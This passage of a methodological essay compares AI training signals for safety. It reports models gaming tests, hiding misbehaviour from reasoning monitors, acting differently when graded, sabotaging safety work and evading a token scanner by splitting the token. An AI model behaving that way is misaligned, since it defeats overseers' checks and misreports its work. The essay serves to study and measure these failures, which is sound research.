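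*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies the same question with the Price equation, which biologists use to explain how a trait spreads through a population. For the responses to one problem, an update changes the average trait score by:

$$\Delta\bar{s}=\underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}(w,s)}_{\text{selection}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\,w\,\Delta s\,]}_{\text{transmission}}$$

Here s is the trait score of a response, Δs is the change in that score, and w is the response's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The covariance and the average are computed over the model's responses before the update. The selection term is positive if responses with more of the trait become more likely. The transmission term covers changes in the score of the same response, which can happen when the trait is a feature of the model's internal activity. The transmission term is zero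 for test tampering because a text that tampers with a test does so both before and after the update.

Suppose 10% of rollouts tamper with the tests. Of these, 80% pass, compared with 40% of honest rollouts, so the overall pass rate is 44%. An update makes every passing rollout 10% more likely and every failing one about 8% less likely, which raises the tampering rate from 10% to 10.6%. If such updates continued until only passing rollouts remained, the task score would be 100% and the tampering rate would reach 18%, the share of passing rollouts that tampered at the start.

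The equation works the same way whether tampering causes success or merely accompanies it. In the experiment, the researchers trained a model with GRPO on grade-school mathematics and tracked features that a sparse autoencoder had found in its internal activity. Features that initially correlated with higher reward became stronger and those that correlated with lower reward became weaker, though the size and timing of the changes varied. These were ordinary features in a mathematics task, so the result doesn't show that an early correlation can predict how a dangerous trait will develop over a long training run. The features also levelled off while accuracy was still improving. Because a trait and a task score can change at different times, the ranking of two training signals may depend on when testers compare them.

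### Equal compute, equal performance or equal distance

One model may have learned much more than the other from the same amount of compute. In the invented example below, the task score counts only work that independent markers accept, and a separate set of tasks measures reward hacking.

| Compute, exaFLOPs | Outcome RL: task score | Outcome RL: hacking | Process-based: task score | Process-based: hacking |
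|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 1% | 30% | 1% |
| 2 | 50% | 2% | 40% | 2% |
| 4 | 60% | 5% | 50% | 4% |
| 8 | 66% | 9% | 60% | 8% |

At equal task scores, process-based training always has the higher hacking rate. When both models score 60%, for instance, the process-trained one hacks in 8% of tasks and the other in 5%. At equal compute its rate is never higher, but it looks safer there only because it has taught the model less.

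A developer who has a fixed budget and will use whatever model results should still compare signals at equal compute. If the developer instead plans to train until the model reaches a required level of ability, the signals should be compared at equal performance. When training with one signal never gets the model to that level, this comparison is impossible, and researchers should say so instead of extrapolating.

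The performance measure has to exclude gains from misbehaviour. Farquhar and colleagues compared step-wise approval with ordinary RL in the test-writing task from the first section, a loan-application task and small grid worlds. In the test-writing task, the approval-trained model is expected to get less reward, so matching at equal reward would pair the finished version of it with an early version of the RL-trained model, perhaps from before that model had learned to write trivial tests. The comparison could miss the behaviour that the approval method is meant to prevent. Matching on an independent measure of code quality removes the advantage from hacking. A hack can also appear late and suddenly, so researchers should plot the hacking rate against quality for the whole run.

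The third option is to compare models that have moved equally far from their starting point. The usual measure of distance is a KL divergence:

$$D=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Researchers sample responses y from the trained model π_θ on a set of prompts x, compute each response's log-probability under both the trained model and the starting model π₀, and average the difference. The result depends on the prompts, because a model can change a lot on mathematics and hardly at all in conversation. Longer responses also tend to give larger values, because the difference adds up over tokens.

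Comparing signals at equal distance from the starting model can help show why one has fewer side effects. *RL's Razor* (Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal, 2025) argues that online RL, which learns from rollouts sampled during training, forgets less than imitation. RL might move the model less for the same gain in the task, or it might do less damage for the same amount of movement. If the advantage disappears at equal distance, the first explanation is better. In the distillation experiments by Piskorz and colleagues, forgetting depended mainly on the learning rate, so this comparison should also vary the learning rate for each signal.

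The distance training moves a model is by itself a poor measure of safety, because a harmless change can require a larger move than a harmful one. Suppose training raises the share of responses that tamper with a test from 2% to 10%. The smallest KL divergence that can produce this change is 0.08. Raising the share of answers in a box from 27% to 99%, which is harmless, requires at least 1.24, about 15 times as much.

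### Rewarding good behaviour at equal compute

Jagadeesh and colleagues ran an unusually well-controlled test of side effects, though they compared rewards within RL rather than the three training signals. They wrote synthetic conversations that put pressure on 15 desirable traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction. In one, a user wants a risky update pushed to 620 warehouse robots for cosmetic reasons. A set of criteria for each conversation determined the reward. They trained one model with 5% of its RL training on these conversations and the rest on a standard mixture. The baseline had the same starting model and compute but trained only on the standard mixture.

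| Measure | Standard RL | With 5% trait training |
|---|---|---|
| New conversations testing the traits | 0.406 | 0.607 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 76.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 23.4% | 30.5% |
| Refusals on alignment tests | 13.2% | 23.9% |
| Refusals in everyday chat | 1.5% | 2.7% |

The trait-trained model did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 independent tests of alignment, safety and health advice, and its average score over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After correction for the number of tests, 30 gains and three losses were statistically significant. The model also matched or beat the baseline on every capability test, so learning less does not explain its better safety results.

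Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a third model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and instruction-following. It didn't significantly improve on any of ten representative tests, whereas the model trained with the trait reward improved on seven. Because the conversations were the same, the reward is the most likely cause of the gains.

The gains also extended beyond the subject of the training. When the training conversations covered only health, scores for avoiding reward hacking on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Scores on a general misalignment test improved from 0.840 to 0.877, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.27).

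More frequent refusals explain at most part of the improvement. Where neither model refused, the trait-trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests. However, its refusals in everyday chat nearly doubled, which is an unwanted side effect. The reported error bars cover variation between test samples, so they don't show how much a second training run might differ.

Another of the study's results lacks a matched baseline. The researchers fine-tuned two models to give bad medical advice. The general misalignment score fell by 0.36 for a model that had not been through RL and by 0.08 for the trait-trained model. The models differed in RL compute as well as reward, and the researchers acknowledge that large amounts of any RL might make behaviour harder to change. Repeating the test on the standard-RL baseline would show whether the trait reward caused the smaller drop.

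### When reward hacking spreads to other behaviour

A small rate of reward hacking would matter more if it made a model worse in other ways. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave models factual knowledge about reward hacks, then trained them with RL in exploitable environments. The models learned to hack, and at about the same point in training they began to misbehave in unrelated ways, including trying to sabotage safety work.

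The timing suggests that learning to hack changed the models more broadly, but the prior knowledge makes it hard to say how often this would happen in ordinary training. Models instructed to misbehave during training are less likely to do so later without those instructions, and MacDiarmid and colleagues used a similar method to reduce the wider misbehaviour. Two runs with the same reward and amount of hacking can therefore have different side effects if their prompts are worded differently, so a comparison of signals should keep the training prompts identical.

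A later experiment, described in Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, found a narrower effect. Qi and colleagues at Anthropic (August 2026) trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The model cheated readily on tasks that looked like benchmarks. On alignment tests that involved no hacking or grading, it did no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But when the researchers told it in a prompt that its work would be graded, and made a grader visible, they could get it to do things it had otherwise refused.

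The two experiments used different models and training, so they don't show how far hacking usually spreads. But the model in the second experiment would have seemed safe if tested only in ordinary conversations, and generally untrustworthy if tested only on benchmark-like tasks. Running every scenario both with and without signs of grading would show whether a model's behavior depends on them.

### Reasoning that monitors can still read

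A model's written reasoning can reveal misbehaviour that is not visible in its final answer. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues (2025) for cases in which the answer looked harmless while the reasoning showed deception or an intent to subvert training. Penalising such reasoning during training may teach the model to conceal its intentions while it continues to misbehave.

The reason, Apollo Research explains, is that a penalty applies only to misbehaviour the overseer detects, so undetected misbehaviour that helps with the task keeps its full reward. Suppose a model plans tampering openly in 10% of rollouts and tampers without revealing it in another 1%. A monitor reads the reasoning and cancels the reward for the open cases. As before, 80% of the undetected tampering and 40% of the honest work passes. If training continues until only rewarded rollouts remain, total tampering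 falls from 11% to 2.2%, but hidden tampering rises from 1% to 2.2%, and the monitor detects none of it.

The three training signals put different pressure on a model's reasoning. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk on preventing models from covertly pursuing unintended goals, describes an RL stage that rewarded only actions, so that the model would not learn to trick a grader of its reasoning. The earlier imitation stage put some pressure on the reasoning, because the model learned from worked examples. Process-based training that scores written steps applies the most direct pressure, so its supposed safety advantage depends partly on whether those steps remain an honest account of the model's reasoning.

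Outcome RL doesn't guarantee readable reasoning either, as R1-Zero showed. A comparison should therefore measure readability after each kind of training, using cases of misbehaviour that testers identified from evidence other than the reasoning, such as file logs. Jagadeesh and colleagues found no loss of monitorability from their trait training.

### Models that recognise tests

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a lower rate of misbehaviour may only mean that it recognises tests more often. Suppose two models misbehave in 10% of situations that they take to be real and never in those they recognise as tests. One recognises 20% of the tests and the other 80%. Their measured rates are 8% and 2%, although they would behave identically in use. Recognising a test can also raise the measured rate. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, signs of grading made the model behave worse.

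Testers can reduce the problem by using real requests. Of the 53 tests in Jagadeesh and colleagues' comparison, 16 drew on data from real use of OpenAI's products, and the trait-trained model did better on 14 of them. The average gain on those 16 was 3.6 points, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37. Some of that difference may come from test recognition, but real requests may also contain fewer temptations and so leave less room to improve.

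Another precaution is to use tests that are newer than the model. Anthropic reports that RL, imitation of good responses and training on documents about its principles each reduced Claude's misbehaviour in unfamiliar honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. It ran most of its experiments on models whose pre-training ended before it published its main test, so those models could not have read about the test in pre-training. They could still have noticed that the situation was contrived.

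Good behaviour in a test can also come from the wrong motive. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an RL agent that always found a coin at the right-hand end of a game level and learned to run right rather than look for the coin. Similarly, a language model that seeks a grader's approval behaves just like one that pursues the intended goal, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

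The researchers separate these motives by fine-tuning models on synthetic documents that change the models' beliefs about what the grader rewards. If a model's behaviour follows the new beliefs, it was probably seeking approval. Apollo Research reports on its page *Scheming research* that production RL increased reward-seeking, even as visible misbehaviour has been falling in the most advanced models. Anyone who counted only visible misbehaviour when comparing models could record that trend as a safety gain.

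### Rare events and unequal effort

Zero incidents in 100 trials is weak evidence of safety. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no incidents in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that remains plausible:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If 100 trials produce no incidents, the 95% upper confidence limit on the incident rate is about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without an incident, and even at 0.1%, a model that performs a million tasks a day would cause 1,000 incidents daily.

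Comparing two signals takes even more trials. Testers need about 3,100 trials per model to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference between rates of 1% and 2%. Repeating a few scenarios many times doesn't fully substitute for running that many independent trials. If each scenario either always provokes the behaviour or never does, 1,000 trials spread over 20 scenarios give only as much information as 20 trials, and a rate of up to 14% would still be plausible even if testers saw no incidents.

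Testers can make rare behaviour easier to observe by searching for prompts that provoke it, but they have to search equally hard with every model. Suppose each new prompt has a 2% chance of provoking a particular violation. Testers will see it at least once 18% of the time with ten prompts and 87% of the time with 100. If developers test a rival's model with 100 prompts and their own with ten, their own model will usually look safer even if the two are identical.

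Using the same prompts on both models avoids that error but can introduce another, because prompts developed by trial and error on the baseline may not suit the other model. Jagadeesh and colleagues gave both of their models the same harmful instructions before health questions. Instructions to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the baseline's average score from 0.395 to 0.144 and the trait-trained model's from 0.455 to about 0.336. The trait-trained model was therefore more resistant to those instructions. Testing whether it also resists a determined attacker would require a separate search for attacks on each model, with the same number of attempts and the same access to the model's weights.

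## Weighing safety against task performance

Once researchers have measured how well each training signal works and how often it leads to misbehaviour, they need a rule for choosing among the signals. In the invented results below, the task score is the share of tasks that independent markers accept as honestly completed. The incident rate is the share of all tasks, passed or failed, in which the model breaks a rule.

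| Signal | Task score | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome RL | 70% | 12% |
| Process-based training | 64% | 5% |
| Imitation | 52% | 2% |

Four common rules give four different answers.

| Rule | Premise | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto frontier: drop any method that another beats on every measure | A higher task score and fewer incidents are both better | All three stay |
| Threshold: allow at most 3% incidents, then take the best task score | Some incident rates are unacceptable however good the work is | Imitation |
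| Alignment tax: take the signal that gives up the least performance per incident avoided | Safety is worth buying where it is cheapest | Process-based training |
| Weights: subtract half a point for each point of incidents | Incidents and completed tasks have a known exchange rate | Outcome RL |

### What each rule takes for granted

The **Pareto frontier** requires the weakest assumption, but it often can't rank two methods. If scores on different measures were unrelated, one method would beat the other on both of two measures half the time. With a task score and five kinds of misbehaviour, it would win on all six only 3% of the time. The frontier is still useful for discarding clearly inferior methods before anyone has to agree on values. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for office agents, uses it this way. It plots success against response time, tokens and tool calls, marks the models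 that another model beats, and reports compliance with rules separately.

With a **threshold** of 3%, incident rates of 2.9% and 3.1% get opposite results, and improvement below the line earns no credit. A threshold also requires precise measurement. Six incidents in 300 tasks is a rate of 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%, so imitation's true rate might be above the threshold. Developers can address both problems by basing the threshold on the harm that a particular use can tolerate, and by requiring the upper end of the interval to fall below it. The sharp cut-off is then deliberate, because no amount of extra performance should excuse a method from meeting it.

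The **alignment tax** is the performance that developers give up to make a model safer. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Askell and colleagues (2021) with the first study of it. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}}=\Phi(\theta_{\text{before}})-\Phi(\theta_{\text{after}})$$

Φ is the score on a set of general tests, and θ is the model's parameters before or after safety training. To compare signals, researchers can replace the "before" model with one trained on the best-performing signal. In the invented results, process-based training scores 6 points lower on performance than that model, and its incident rate is 7 points lower, so it loses 0.86 points of performance for each point of incidents avoided. Imitation loses 18 points and avoids 10, or 1.8 per point. Researchers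 can also state the tax in compute. If process-based training needed 12 exaFLOPs to reach the 70% that outcome RL reaches with 8, its tax would be 50% more compute, though its incident rate might have risen by then.

The size of the tax depends on the baseline. If the markers had missed successful cheating and scored outcome RL at 79% and process-based training at 67%, the tax would have appeared to be 12 points instead of 6. Losing little performance per incident prevented also doesn't make the remaining 5% acceptable. But the tax helps predict which safety techniques developers will adopt. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that they are more likely to adopt techniques that reduce performance only slightly and are simple to add to existing training.

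Safety training does not always reduce task performance. The trait training by Jagadeesh and colleagues lowered no capability score. *Safety Tax* (2025), however, found that reasoning models reasoned worse after safety training. The dataset that improved safety more, a collection of direct refusals, also reduced accuracy more. The paper concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, points out that studies of this trade-off measure different things, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together without assuming a loss.

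A weight λ combines the task score S and the incident rate I into one number, S − λI. With λ = 0.5, outcome RL gets 64, process-based training 61.5 and imitation 51. Outcome RL scores highest for any λ below 0.86, process-based training from there up to 4, and imitation above 4. Anyone who chooses λ after seeing the results can therefore choose which method scores highest.

Every choice between training signals implies an exchange rate, λ, between incidents and completed tasks, even if nobody states it. Choosing imitation over process-based training means losing 12 completed tasks to avoid three incidents, which implies that avoiding one incident is worth at least four tasks. Publishing the range of λ over which each signal is preferable lets readers apply their own values.

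A weighted sum can also rule out a method that is on the Pareto frontier. If process-based training had scored 60% with 9% incidents, it would still be on the frontier, but it would not rank first at any value of λ, because λ would have to be above 3.3 for it to beat outcome RL and below 1.1 for it to beat imitation. With an incident threshold of 10%, it would rank first.

Researchers testing the causal claim can report a signal's effects on performance and on incidents as separate findings, so they don't need any of these rules. Someone choosing a training recipe needs a rule and should choose it before seeing the results.

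### Whether misbehaviour belongs in the task score

One option is to count a task as complete only if the model broke no rules. *HarmonyGuard* (2025), a study of web agents, calls this measure completion under policy:

$$\text{CuP}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}C_iP_i$$

Here N is the number of tasks, C is 1 if the agent completes the task, and P is 1 if it complies with the policy. *AutoOntologyBench* (2026) similarly reports both success and "valid" success.

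How much this changes a score depends on the test. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) found violations in 11 of 341 successful attempts at airline customer-service tasks. An attempt succeeds only if the final database matches the expected one, so a forbidden change usually makes the attempt fail anyway. On AgentDojo, which tests whether agents obey instructions planted by an attacker, 71 of 570 successes included a violation.

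Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, found far more violations on an earlier version of the customer-service test. Between 27% and 78% of the runs scored as successes included a violation, depending on the model and the type of task, and excluding those runs changed the ranking of the models. But they also counted false statements to customers, which a database check can't detect. Their judge was GPT-5, one of the three models they compared.

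Cao and colleagues object to scores in which good performance can make up for a violation. Their objection is a good reason to give cheating no credit, since a model that edits a test hasn't done the task. But completion under policy can't replace a separate incident rate, because it gives zero both to an agent that fails harmlessly and to one that deletes a customer's records and then fails. A fuller evaluation gives credit only for honest successes and counts incidents over all attempts. If a weighted sum then subtracts incidents as well, a successful cheat lowers the model's score twice, through the lost credit and the penalty. That may be appropriate, but the penalty's weight, λ, should be chosen with this in mind.

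### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, the evaluation organisation METR published a result that changed more than twentyfold depending on how it treated cheating. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

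| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Attempt discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model completes two of eight long tasks honestly, cheats on five and fails one. Its success rate is 25% if testers count cheating as failure, 67% if they discard those attempts and 88% if they count cheating as success. Its time horizon is shorter than these tasks under the first rule and longer under the other two.

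METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Discarding attempts left it without data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond what its tasks can measure. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, METR concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI supplied those scores and had to approve the post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* places 11.3 hours about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, so the model's rank also depends on how cheating attempts are counted.

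The same thing can happen when training signals differ in how often they lead to cheating. In the previous section's example, the two models passed 65 and 59 of 100 programming tasks, 15 and one of them by tampering with the tests. The three rules give these scores:

| Treatment of tampering | Outcome RL | Process-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 50.0% | 58.0% |
| Attempt discarded | 58.8% | 58.6% |
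| Success | 65.0% | 59.0% |

Counting tampering as failure measures the honest work that the model delivered. This may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve some of those 15 tasks honestly. Counting tampering as success measures the ability to get a passing result by any means, which matters when testers are looking for dangerous capabilities. Discarding the attempts with tampering assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, which is unlikely if it cheats mainly when a task is too hard.

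Without the loopholes, the outcome RL model would probably pass between 50 and 65 tasks and the other model 58 or 59. The results therefore don't show which model learned more from its training signal. Researchers could find out by closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks.

The ranking also depends on how reliably testers detect tampering. If they missed nine of the 15 cases, outcome RL would lead by 59% to 58% even under the strictest rule. METR warns that if future models show far fewer undesirable tendencies, that may be because they have learned to evade detection. A low rate of detected cheating is evidence in favour of a training signal only if the detector works equally well on both models.

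### Reward and harm in MACHIAVELLI

Pan and colleagues introduced the MACHIAVELLI benchmark in 2023 to measure how reward and ethical behaviour conflict. It contains 134 text-based games in which an agent makes choices that advance a story. Each choice has labels for the points it earns and for harms such as deception, killing and seeking power. Pan and colleagues reported that an agent trained by RL to earn points behaved less ethically than one choosing at random. Agents based on language models earned more points than the random agent and did less harm.

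Pan and colleagues selected the 30 games behind these results because points and harms went together in them. A reader who tried to reproduce the benchmark objected that this builds the conclusion into the test. The paper does state the selection rule, and a benchmark for methods of reducing harm needs games where scoring points conflicts with avoiding harm. That justifies using the games to test such methods, but not as evidence of how often training for reward causes harm.

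The same reader pointed out that the agents had very different preparation. The RL agent practised each game about 500 times, or perhaps 8,000 counting its parallel copies. The language models had no practice and saw only the current scene. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of practice. According to *Porting MACHIAVELLI to Inspect*, a post about a newer version of the benchmark, the original code made a random choice whenever a model failed to give a valid one. This would pull the scores of models that are bad at following instructions towards those of the random agent.

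In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) reran the comparison on ten of the 30 games, using the small model Llama 2 instead of GPT-4. They scaled violations so that the random agent scores 100. The last column divides violations by points.

| Agent | Points | Violations | Violations per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100.0 | 8.3 |
| RL | 29.7 | 162.1 | 5.5 |
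| RL with a harm penalty | 27.7 | 105.7 | 3.8 |
| Llama 2 | 12.8 | 103.6 | 8.1 |
| Llama 2 with an ethical prompt | 12.4 | 97.0 | 7.8 |

The RL agent committed 62% more violations than the random one, but fewer per point. Total violations matter more to the people harmed, while violations per point matter more if someone will keep running agents until they reach a fixed total score. Pan and colleagues' harm penalty reduced the RL agent's points by 7% and its violations by 35%. So most of the extra harm was unnecessary for its high score, and the alignment tax was small in these games.

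### Safety tests that measure ability

A decision rule can also fail because the safety score mostly reflects general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested for this with 26 chat models. They combined 12 capability benchmarks into one ability score, which captured about 71% of the variation between models. They then calculated its rank correlation with each safety test, where a higher score means safer behaviour.

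| Safety test | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (recognising moral norms) | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 0.81 |
| Resistance to human-written jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Avoiding sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | −0.67 |

Around half of the safety tests tracked ability closely. The average correlation between two capability benchmarks was 0.68, so TruthfulQA tracked general ability at least as closely as capability benchmarks usually track one another. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in ability as progress in safety. A weighted sum of a mathematics score and TruthfulQA would partly count ability twice, and so favour whichever training signal improved ability more.

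Ren and colleagues worry mainly about high positive correlations between safety scores and ability, but negative correlations, like the one on the sycophancy test, can make a signal that taught the model less look safer. The correlations come from models that differ in many ways, so they don't show how one model's safety score changes with more training. A test whose scores rise with ability can also measure a real benefit, since a model that knows more may spread fewer falsehoods.

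*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in newer models, using 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability tests than to one another, and for privacy and unsafe behaviour the relationship to capability was negative. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The findings held for models released before and after October 2024, but the study excluded multi-turn tests, so it provides little evidence about agents.

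Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined agent tests on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of agents' actions are unsafe, and 52.7% of them are. The main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model identifies with the share of its "unsafe" answers that are correct. A model that always answers "unsafe" gets 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.690, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results. Training that only made a model answer "unsafe" more often could therefore raise its safety score. Another test, AgentHarm, counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it lacks the skill to complete the task.

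Wang, Han and colleagues also found an apparent trade-off between two of the safety tests with seven models (rank correlation −0.64), but it disappeared with 18 (0.02). A comparison of three training signals has only three points. Even if safety and task performance were unrelated, there would be a one-in-three chance that the signals ranked in exactly the same or exactly the opposite order on both.

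## A design for comparing the three signals

Nobody has run the experiment proposed below. It compares imitation, process-based training and outcome RL on one kind of task, fixing bugs in real software. Its budgets, working hours and results are invented unless attributed to a named source.

### The task and the claim

In each task, the model gets a bug report and a copy of a software project inside a sealed container. It can edit files, run commands and run the project's own tests. When it stops, a program copies the project to another machine and runs hidden tests there. An attempt is an honest success if it passes those tests and breaks no stated rule, such as the rule against editing test files.

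The experiment tests a recipe claim, that one signal yields more honest successes than another on an equal budget. Each arm (a group of runs trained in the same way) can therefore use its own data and settings. The controls give some evidence about causes, but the experiment can't completely isolate the signal's effect.

The containers have no internet connection, and the project's version history stops before the fix. OpenAI also blocked internet access in its own frontier training, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The hidden tests belong on another machine, as an incident in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) shows. A model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions and tried to recover them from the evaluation's servers. When a scanner blocked the model's access token, the model split the token into two pieces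 and reassembled them while its program was running.

### Starting models and their exposure

The experiment uses two base models, Olmo 3 (7 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (8 billion). Base models would rarely fix anything, so both first imitate the same 500 demonstrations of tool use, on tasks that appear nowhere else in the experiment. The results therefore apply only to models that can already use the tools.

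For Olmo, the researchers search the published training data for every bug report and fix. They can't do this for Qwen, so they give it the partial-problem test, with brand-new reports as the baseline. All test tasks come from fixes written after all the models, including the teacher and the grader, were released.

### What each arm does

**Imitation.** An open-weight teacher with 32 billion parameters attempts the 3,000 training tasks, and the student imitates the attempts that pass the hidden tests. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) points out that the student imitates every step of a demonstration, including any useless steps before a working fix. Engineers therefore spend this arm's supervision hours removing or repairing demonstrations with such steps.

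**Process-based training.** Engineers judge each action in a sample of the student's attempts, using only what the student had seen by then. They mark down repeated exploration, loops that make no progress and commands that yield no information, three of the faults listed in *From Patches to Trajectories*. That paper measures progress towards a known fix, but here the engineers don't see the fix, because it would give this arm information about the outcome. A grader model trained on their labels scores every action during RL. Each token's weight depends only on the score of the action it belongs to.

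The grader sees the model's commands and their results but not its written reasoning, so that training puts no direct pressure on the reasoning. An automatic check of the grader's inputs is needed to catch any reasoning that gets through. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that graders in some of OpenAI's RL training accidentally had access to the model's reasoning, and that Anthropic made the same mistake.

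**Outcome RL.** GRPO samples eight rollouts per task, and each rollout that passes the hidden tests receives a reward of 1. Engineers spend the hours allotted to this arm strengthening tests that a wrong fix could pass.

### The ledger and three budget levels

The three levels are 50, 150 and 450 exaFLOPs per run, counting the student, teacher, graders and monitors. The lowest is close to the scale of an existing imitation study. *SWE-Next* (2026) trained software agents on 3,700 attempts by Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini, with up to four passes over the data. If attempts average 24,000 tokens, training an 8-billion-parameter student for four passes would take about 24 exaFLOPs. Only Anthropic and OpenAI can count the teachers' FLOPs, so this design uses an open-weight teacher.

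The arms also get equal human hours. The next table is an invented ledger for one run at the middle level.

| Arm | Training the student, exaFLOPs | Teacher, grader and monitor, exaFLOPs | Hours of supervision | Hours building environments | Tuning runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 77 | 73 | 120 | 500 | 10 of 15 exaFLOPs |
| Process-based training | 107 | 43 | 320 | 300 | 6 of 25 exaFLOPs |
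| Outcome RL | 143 | 7 | 120 | 500 | 5 of 30 exaFLOPs |

Every arm uses 150 exaFLOPs for the run, another 150 for tuning, and 620 human hours. Building the containers takes 300 of those hours and writing hidden tests takes 200, which leaves 120. Process-based training needs no hidden tests, so its engineers spend the 200 hours on more labels. At ten minutes per attempt, they can label 1,920 attempts instead of 720. At the other two levels, the remaining 120 hours become 40 or 360.

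This budget covers about 16,000 demonstrations for imitation, 50,000 rollouts for process-based training and 66,000 rollouts for outcome RL. Outcome RL gets more rollouts than process-based training because none of its budget goes to a grader.

The monitor watches for dangerous actions during training. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds 20% to the inference compute it covers (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). Generating rollouts takes about a quarter of the compute in outcome RL, so monitoring them at the same rate would add about 5% to the run's total compute.

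### Tuning and advocates

Each arm has an advocate, a researcher who knows the method well and wants it to win. The advocates set their search ranges before any trials begin and can divide their tuning compute as they like between many short trials and a few long ones. They see results only on 200 development tasks, never on the test set. The advocate for imitation could start from the learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ and batch size of 8 used in *SWE-Next*.

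All arms use one codebase, so that a software fault is less likely to affect only one of them. NeMo RL, an open-source library, supports imitation, GRPO and reward model training, according to NVIDIA's *How to Run an Autoresearch Workflow with RL Agent Skills*. In the same post, a coding agent built a visual counting task and trained a small model on it, raising accuracy from 25.0% to 96.9%. Agents could run the tuning trials here too, but every trial they launch has to count toward the tuning budget. Otherwise an advocate could use an agent to run more trials than the ledger shows.

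### Controls

The baseline is the starting model with full elicitation. Researchers tune its prompt, worked examples and sampling settings on the development tasks until three changes in a row improve performance by less than a preset threshold. Without this control, researchers could mistake learning to use the tools properly for learning to repair software.

Another arm trains the student to imitate its own successful attempts. It has no teacher and uses the hidden tests, as outcome RL does, but it ignores failures. The student attempts the tasks in several rounds. After each round, training starts again from the same initial model, using all the successes so far. *CUA-Master* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, uses this procedure to avoid drift.

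This control also matters for safety. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, Google DeepMind, 2026) traces two odd behaviours of an imitation-trained Gemini model, confusion about dates and blackmail in a contrived scenario, largely to the teacher. Having another teacher answer small sets of prompts removed the behaviours, but dropping those prompts did not. If the imitation arm misbehaves and the own-success arm doesn't, the teacher is the first possible cause to check.

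The last control is outcome RL with random rewards, given as often as the model would have earned real ones. Any improvement it produces didn't require correct feedback.

### Test conditions, runs and test tasks

Every model gets the same tools, a limit of 32,768 tokens and 40 commands per attempt, and four attempts at each test task. All trained arms share one prompt, and the researchers also test them with the prompt that worked best for the baseline. The hidden tests run on the project as it stands when the attempt ends, so no answer extractor is needed. People who did not help write the training tests write the hidden tests for the test set. Because code can pass tests and still be poor, engineers also review 200 patches per arm without knowing which arm produced them.

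The number of runs and tasks follows from the smallest gap worth detecting, here 5 points of honest success. The standard error (SE) of the gap between two arms is approximately:

$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{\tau^2}{M}+\frac{2v}{M\,n\,a}$$

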